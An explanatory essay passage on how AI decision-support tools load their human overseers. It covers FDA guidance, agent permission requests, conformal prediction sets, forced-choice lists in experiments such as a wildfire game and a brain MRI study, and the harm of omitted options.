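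The FDA relaxed the policy in January 2026. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) still accepts lists but not a single specific output under Criterion 3. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. Software may therefore suggest one particular antibiotic, or one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes that the agency also dropped a passage contrasting a single output with a list, and calls the change "a bit confusing".

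A list is still legally safer for the developer. It meets Criterion 3 outright, while a developer who offers one answer has to be confident that the FDA would agree that no other was appropriate. Protection from automation bias would justify some extra reading, but a ranked list probably won't make doctors more sceptical of its first entry. The radiologists who used GPT-4 followed its wrong first answers more often when it also gave four alternatives.

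The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions fails Criterion 4 because a clinician "is unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis" of the advice. An alarm for sepsis or stroke therefore counts as a device. The 2022 guidance also counted urgency against software under Criterion 3, but urgency now matters only under Criterion 4, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), another presentation by FDA officials.

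The FDA treats lack of time as a feature of medical emergencies, but a long list of options can cause it in any clinic. One of the agency's examples is software that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient and cites the full reports of the studies behind the ranking. The FDA expects the doctor to have enough time and training to assess those studies. If the software lists five drugs with two studies each, and she needs ten minutes per study, she has 100 minutes of reading for one patient. The decision isn't urgent, but she may have a dozen other patients that day.

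The guidance advises developers to avoid information overload by showing the most relevant information first and the details on request. It sets no maximum length for a list, and it isn't legally binding.

### Agents that outpace their reviewers

AI agents can create far more work for an overseer than a list of drugs does. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn of "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene". Oversight saturates when the load passes 1.

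Twenty agents can be enough to overload one supervisor. If each asks for permission every three minutes, the supervisor gets 400 requests an hour. In Yan's experiment, people spent about 8 to 12 seconds on each permission prompt. At 8 seconds each, 400 requests take 53 minutes, a load of 0.89. At 12 seconds they take 80 minutes, a load of 1.33. The supervisor can keep up at the faster pace, but has only about seven minutes an hour to spare, enough for one request that needs five minutes of thought.

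A company can start another 20 agents in a moment, whereas the number of diagnoses a hospital has to make is limited by its number of patients. Agents can also do more between requests for human input, which reduces interruptions but means each piece of work takes longer to review. Reid and colleagues focus mainly on agents that deal with other agents, sometimes from other organisations, where one supervisor may not be able to see or stop everything that matters.

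### When AI reduces the load

Evidence from health care seems to contradict the idea that AI overwhelms the people who use it. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of 2,885 health professionals in seven countries. Thirteen of the studies covered note-taking AI, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Clinicians who used it reported less time pressure and effort, both by more than a standard deviation, and their odds of burnout were about half as high as before.

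Only two studies contributed to the combined results for time pressure and effort, and three to the result for burnout. Reported mental demand also fell, but the confidence interval was also consistent with no change. Most participants in the note-taking studies had volunteered to try the software early, and many studies had no control group. Two randomised trials, with 238 and 66 clinicians, provide better evidence. They found less task load or exhaustion among clinicians who had the software.

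Other kinds of AI had mixed effects. The table gives results from four of the studies in the review. The workload scores come from the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on which a higher score means more work.

| Tool | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note-taking in US outpatient clinics | Minutes on notes per appointment | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Decision tool for major blood transfusions, compared with paper | Workload score | 64.5 | 57.1 |
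| Sepsis alerts in a children's emergency department | Workload score | 43 | 57 |
| Detection software for prostate scans | Minutes of reading time | 15.7 | 23.1 |

The workload of overseeing an AI tool depends on whether the tool removes a task or adds a judgement. Note-taking software removes most of the writing and leaves the doctor one draft, which she can check quickly because she was in the room for the conversation. The transfusion tool replaced a paper guide for a decision that staff had to make anyway. With a sepsis alert, staff have to consider a question they might not have raised about that child, and the prostate software gives the radiologist extra findings to accept or reject. The sepsis alert may still be worth the work if it saves lives, but it uses up review capacity.

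The same product can both save a doctor time and add to her work. If a note-taking program also suggests five possible diagnoses at the end of each note, she spends less time writing but more time evaluating suggestions. A hospital that measured only her total time might see no change and miss both effects.

So the review doesn't contradict the warning about saturation, which concerns systems that generate new things to judge. It also can't show whether clinicians check AI output well. None of the 21 studies used a validated measure of the burden of verification, and people may report less effort partly because they are checking less, for example by signing drafts without reading them.

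Doctors can still use time saved on one task to make judgements elsewhere. A doctor who saves 0.9 minutes on notes per appointment saves 18 minutes a day over 20 appointments. If she needs two minutes to judge each suggested treatment, she can judge nine more in that time, or fewer than one for every two patients. If her clinic fills the 18 minutes with another appointment, she gains no time to judge suggested treatments.

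## Shortening the list before a person sees it

If a doctor has no time to judge more suggestions, the system can show her fewer. The simplest way to do this is to cut every list to the same length, say three entries. But some cases need only one entry, and in others the right answer may be fifth on the list.

*Conformal prediction* instead varies the list's length from case to case. It produces a *prediction set*, a short list that contains the right answer at a rate chosen in advance.

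### How conformal prediction works

Suppose a hospital wants its lists to include the right diagnosis at least 80% of the time. It collects nine past cases that the AI system didn't train on and whose diagnoses doctors have since confirmed. For each case, the system gives every possible diagnosis a probability. The case's score is 1 minus the probability of the confirmed diagnosis. A high score means the system gave the right diagnosis a low probability.

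| Past case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right diagnosis | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Score | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

With n past cases and a target rate r, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1) × r, rounded up, counting from the lowest score. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.80. For each new patient, the system lists every diagnosis that scores 0.80 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.20.

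For one new patient, eczema scores 0.88 and psoriasis 0.07, so his doctor sees only eczema. For another, eczema scores 0.31, a drug reaction 0.26, a skin lymphoma 0.22 and psoriasis 0.11, so his doctor sees the first three.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues explain why this works in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025). If the new case comes from the same mix as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, in which case the right diagnosis passes the cut-off. This holds even if the system's probabilities are inaccurate, but poor probabilities will make the lists long or uninformative.

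Nine cases are too few in practice, because the true rate could easily be 65% or 95% by chance. With 1,000 cases, the true rate would usually be within two or three points of the target.

The rate is also an average over patients. If the list includes the right disease for 94% of 900 patients with common diseases but only 54% of 100 patients with rare ones, overall coverage is still 90%. Hullman and colleagues point out that some researchers have wrongly described the guarantee as applying to the individual. A hospital can set separate cut-offs for groups of patients, but it needs enough past cases in each group.

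### Lists of varying length against lists of three

A list of varying length might help people because it is shorter on average, or because its length shows how sure the system is. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared such lists with fixed lists of three and with no list. Each of the 450 participants did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, picking the emotion in a Reddit comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. The researchers set the cut-off so that both kinds of list would have about the same coverage. Participants could also choose an answer that wasn't on the list.

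| Task | Average length of the varying list | Coverage of the varying list | Coverage of the list of three | AI's first answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 94.1% | 95.0% | 83.3% |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 91.8% | 94.4% | 67.2% |
| Names | 1.82 | 98.2% | 98.3% | 91.1% |

People were significantly more accurate with the varying list than with the fixed list of three on all three tasks. The fixed list was significantly better than no list on only two of the tasks. For emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with the varying list and 55.4% with the fixed one. In a follow-up with another 50 people, a less efficient method produced emotion lists that averaged 2.77 entries, and accuracy fell to 56.9%.

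The effect on speed was less consistent. The varying list made people significantly faster at classifying names but made no significant difference on the other two tasks. Reading a list takes time, which can cancel out the time people save by considering fewer answers.

The varying list helped most when it had only one entry, so much of the benefit may have come from people accepting the AI's answer when it was confident. On emotions and names, the AI's first answer was right more often than the people it was helping. People did worse with the AI's help than without it on some objects that it recognised poorly, such as batteries and blankets.

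Results were less favourable when there were more possible answers. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, asked 600 people to label photos from 1,000 categories, and let them search all the categories. On easy photos, the varying list was no better than a single suggestion or a fixed list of ten, and sometimes worse. It was best for hard photos that the researchers had distorted with effects such as blur or frost. The lists differed in more than length, because only the fixed lists showed the AI's confidence in each label.

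On hard photos without distortion, people given a list of varying length were right 74.2% of the time when the list was relatively short and 52.8% when it was long. Some of this gap is unavoidable because the method produces longer lists for harder photos. But when these people were wrong, the right label was on their list 60% of the time. For the hardest distorted photos, the lists averaged about 91 entries, since a coverage target doesn't limit length.

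### Requiring a choice from the list

A system can also stop people from choosing anything that isn't on the list. The drawback is that a person who knows the right answer can't give it if the list leaves it out. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) tested this restriction with 2,751 people who identified objects in noisy photos from 16 categories. One version of the system made them choose from the list, and the other had an "Other" option that let them pick any category. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the AI alone was right 84.8% of the time. Forced choice gave better accuracy than free choice at all the cut-offs where either version did well.

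The reason is that people who may leave the list sometimes do so when it contains the right answer. With a forced choice, accuracy is coverage R times D, the chance of picking the right answer when it is listed. With a free choice, D changes to some D′, but the person also has a chance g of finding the right answer when the list omits it. Forced choice is better if

R × (D − D′) > (1 − R) × g.

If D is 0.90, D′ is 0.86 and g is 0.30, then at 95% coverage people get 85.5% right with a forced choice and 83.2% with a free one. At 80% coverage, the figures are 72.0% and 74.8%. Accuracy is equal at about 88% coverage.

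Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez found that when people could choose "Other" to answer from outside the list, they missed a listed right answer more often than they found an unlisted one. The misses include cases where people picked a wrong answer from the list, so the comparison doesn't isolate the harm of going outside it.

A person who must choose from a list can't be right more often than the list's coverage allows. A specialist who is right 96% of the time will do worse if she has to use a list with 95% coverage, however well she chooses. She may also know something the system doesn't, such as what a patient told her in the corridor, which makes g larger. The participants in the photo experiment had no such knowledge.

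How much a shorter list helps also depends on the person's skill. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is listed and, at the other extreme, a person who picks from the list at random. If a list shrinks from ten entries with a 90% chance of including the right answer to three entries with an 80% chance, the expert's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, while the guesser's rises from 9% to about 27%. For an expert, the main benefit of the shorter list is the time it saves.

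The list that produces the most right answers can be unacceptable. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, restated here with three diseases, A, B and C, whose probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%. When a patient has A, the doctor picks one of the three at random. When a patient has B or C, the doctor is right 60% of the time and otherwise says A. With all three on the list, she is right in 49% of cases, the best she can do with any conformal list. If the system removes A, the most likely disease, she is right in 60% of cases because she never confuses B with C, but every patient with A gets the wrong diagnosis.

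### The wildfire game

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, applied forced choice to a series of decisions where each affects the next. They recruited 1,600 people online to play 16,000 rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, some of them burning. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire then spreads at random from the others to healthy tiles nearby. A burning tile left alone burns out after three steps. The score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire is over.

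An AI agent, trained on the game, estimates the long-term value of putting out each burning tile. The system rescales these values so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The player can choose an action only if

value ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε (epsilon) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers set. The screen still shows the other burning tiles, but they are faded and the player can't select them.

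If four burning tiles have values of 1, 0.94, 0.85 and 0, a player has two choices at ε = 0.1 and three at ε = 0.2. If the values are 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, she has one choice at either setting. So the list is longer when the AI rates several actions almost equally. At ε = 1 she can choose any burning tile, and at ε = 0 she has to follow the AI, apart from a small random adjustment described below.

With the best setting, around 0.1, players did 29.65% better than people who could choose any tile. They also did 2.31% better than the AI alone, although the AI was far better than people playing alone. Both improvements were statistically significant.

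These percentages refer to tiles lost to the fire, with later losses counting slightly less. If unrestricted players lost 40 tiles, players with the best setting would lose about 28.1 and the AI about 28.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from keeping people away from bad moves, and their own judgement saved only about 0.7 of a tile in this example.

Even that small gain may be slightly overstated because of the optimizer's curse, since the researchers tried dozens of settings and reported the best. But several nearby settings also beat the AI, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

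Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues designed a search for the best ε that doesn't test every value equally. It starts by dividing the range from 0 to 1 in half, and people play a few games at the midpoint of each half, 0.25 and 0.75. The search drops a range if its midpoint does so much worse than the best midpoint that no setting nearby is likely to match it. It then halves the remaining ranges, runs more games at each new midpoint, and repeats this process until it reaches its limit on games.

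The search works only if similar settings give similar results, so the system adds a small random amount, usually less than 0.02, to the value of every action except the best. An action just below the limit therefore sometimes appears, and its chance of appearing rises smoothly as ε increases. Without the random amounts, a tiny increase in ε could suddenly add the same action in many games.

In a test on data from the games people had already played, the search came closer to the best setting than a method that spread the same number of games evenly over 100 settings. One example run was allowed 30,000 games, nearly twice as many as people had played. A hospital could not try out settings on patients this way.

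The experiment used a single game with simple rules, which Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues call a toy. Players had only a short tutorial, so experienced firefighters might gain less from the restriction or lose more. The goal was fixed, since every healthy tile was worth one point. A real commander might let ten hectares burn to save a road that people need to escape, and a system that scored only trees could remove that option.

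The study also had no group that saw the AI's recommendations but could ignore them, so it can't show whether people needed the restriction or would have done as well with advice.

### One diagnosis or three for brain scans

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, varied the length of the list in a more realistic task. Six radiologists in China read the written findings from 500 brain scans and made diagnoses. At least six weeks later, they read the findings again with help from the language model DeepSeek-R1. The model gave one diagnosis, with its reasoning, in straightforward cases and three in difficult ones.

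With the model's help, the radiologists' accuracy rose from 74.6% to 90.6%, and their average reading time fell from 61 to 53 seconds. By the researchers' count, the help changed the diagnosis in 128 of the 500 cases, 104 times for the better and 24 times for the worse. The radiologists always worked without the model first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or memory. They also read text instead of images, so the test left out much of their usual work.

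Wang and colleagues argue that three diagnoses in a plain case would add reading time and mental effort for no benefit. The study can't confirm this, because no group always saw one diagnosis or always saw three. In a separate test on 4,293 reports, the model's own accuracy was 87.1% when it gave one diagnosis for each abnormality. When it gave three, its suggestions covered the right diagnoses in 97.6% of cases.

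The length of the list depended on the type of disease, not on a statistical cut-off. The model had instructions to treat a case as difficult if it might involve a bruise, tumour, abscess, inflammation, loss of myelin (the coating on nerve fibres) or bleeding within the brain. Bleeding around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage) was not among these conditions, and it was the only condition that radiologists diagnosed no better with the model's help. The model sometimes mistook it for a subdural haematoma, another type of bleeding that counted as straightforward, and junior radiologists seem to have accepted its diagnosis. A radiologist who saw only the wrong diagnosis had no alternative from the model to make her reconsider.

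### When the right option disappears

Any system that shortens a list can remove the right answer. The majority vote that Lopez and colleagues used to filter out harmful advice also discarded some good steps, and Penda's colour-coded alerts could hide a useful warning behind a yellow bell. The overseer may never learn that an option was missing, but she is still responsible for the decision.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) measures this harm as the share of all cases that a person would have got right alone but gets wrong with the system. For example, a doctor might be right in 770 of 1,000 cases on her own and in 850 with a restricted list. If the list corrects 100 of her mistakes and causes 20 new ones, the harm is 2%, even though her accuracy has improved by eight percentage points.

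In their tests on photos, every restriction caused some harm, and the settings with the highest accuracy exceeded a harm limit of 1%. They also propose a way to choose a setting that stays within a limit. The designers need n past cases with both the right answer and the answer a person gave alone. For each setting, they count the cases, h, in which the person was right but the list would have left her answer out. They accept the setting if

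(h + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit.

With 999 past cases and a limit of 1%, h can be at most nine. The method assumes that a shorter list never makes a person miss an answer that is still on it. It also treats all mistakes as equal, so a missed cancer counts the same as a missed case of eczema. A hospital would want a much lower limit for some diseases than for others.

One safeguard is to let the overseer open the full list. This gives up some of the benefit of forced choice, since people would sometimes leave a list that contains the right answer. A compromise is to ask the doctor, before the full list opens, to write down which diagnosis she is looking for or why the short list seems wrong. The hospital could also use her notes to see which diagnoses its cut-off might be removing. We don't know how well this compromise would work, because the photo experiment compared only two designs, a locked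 list and a list with an "Other" option.

The hospital can also audit what the system removes by checking the list against an independent answer, such as a biopsy result, the patient's condition a year later, or the diagnosis of a second doctor who saw every option. It can't rely on the recorded diagnoses of doctors who must choose from the list, because they can never record a disease that isn't on it. With 400 independently diagnosed cases, the auditors would expect about 20 omissions at 95% coverage and 40 at 90%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. They would need far more cases to check coverage for a single rare disease.

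### When new cases differ from old ones

The guarantee behind a prediction set holds only if new cases resemble the old ones. A cut-off based on summer patients may fail during flu season, or after a hospital opens a cancer ward.

*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) shows how this can happen with multiple-choice questions that have 12 options. The researchers used one set of questions to choose a cut-off that should keep the right answer on the list 90% of the time. With a fine-tuned model, the lists included the right answer for 94.6% of new questions of the same kind, but for only 84.1% of questions from a second set. Resetting the cut-off with 60 questions from the second set raised the rate to 87.5% on the other 213, and the remaining gap could be chance. The original model, before fine-tuning, exceeded 90% on the second set, but it listed about half of the options.

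Good overall coverage can also hide poor coverage for some cases. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a test in which 10% of the images came from a distorted set. Standard conformal prediction reached 90% coverage overall, but less than that on the images where the model was least reliable. The paper's methods improved coverage for those images without lengthening the lists on average. A hospital should therefore check coverage separately for the patients its system handles worst, and reset the cut-off when its mix of patients changes.

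### Who sets the cut-off

Whoever chooses the coverage rate or ε takes part of the decision away from the overseer. In a hospital with 10,000 cases a year, a 90% target leaves the right diagnosis off about 1,000 lists, while a 95% target leaves it off about 500. A manager who wants to spend less on tests could choose the lower target without the doctors knowing. A locked list may also be hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to override a system's output.

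Restrictions on experts aren't new. De Toni and colleagues mention aircraft systems that prevent pilots from taking certain actions. But pilots can learn in training which actions these systems block, while a doctor can't know which diagnosis a cut-off has removed from a given list. The hospital could at least publish the target, name the person who set it, and show doctors how often the list has been wrong for each disease.

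A review budget would make the choice more explicit. The senior doctor with six cases an hour can judge 18 suggested treatments in 36 minutes. The hospital could show three per case, or one for each of four easy cases and seven for each of two hard ones. Both take the same total time, but with the uneven lists the doctor spends more of it on cases where the AI is less certain.

Uneven lists also make cases wait longer. If cases arrive at random, the average wait is about 4.5 minutes when every list has three treatments and about 8.5 minutes with the uneven lists, because other cases queue behind those with long lists.

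A review budget can also conflict with a coverage target. If the hospital wants 95% coverage and that requires listing an average of five treatments per case, the senior doctor can't keep up. The hospital then has to accept lower coverage, find more reviewers or use a system that ranks its answers better.
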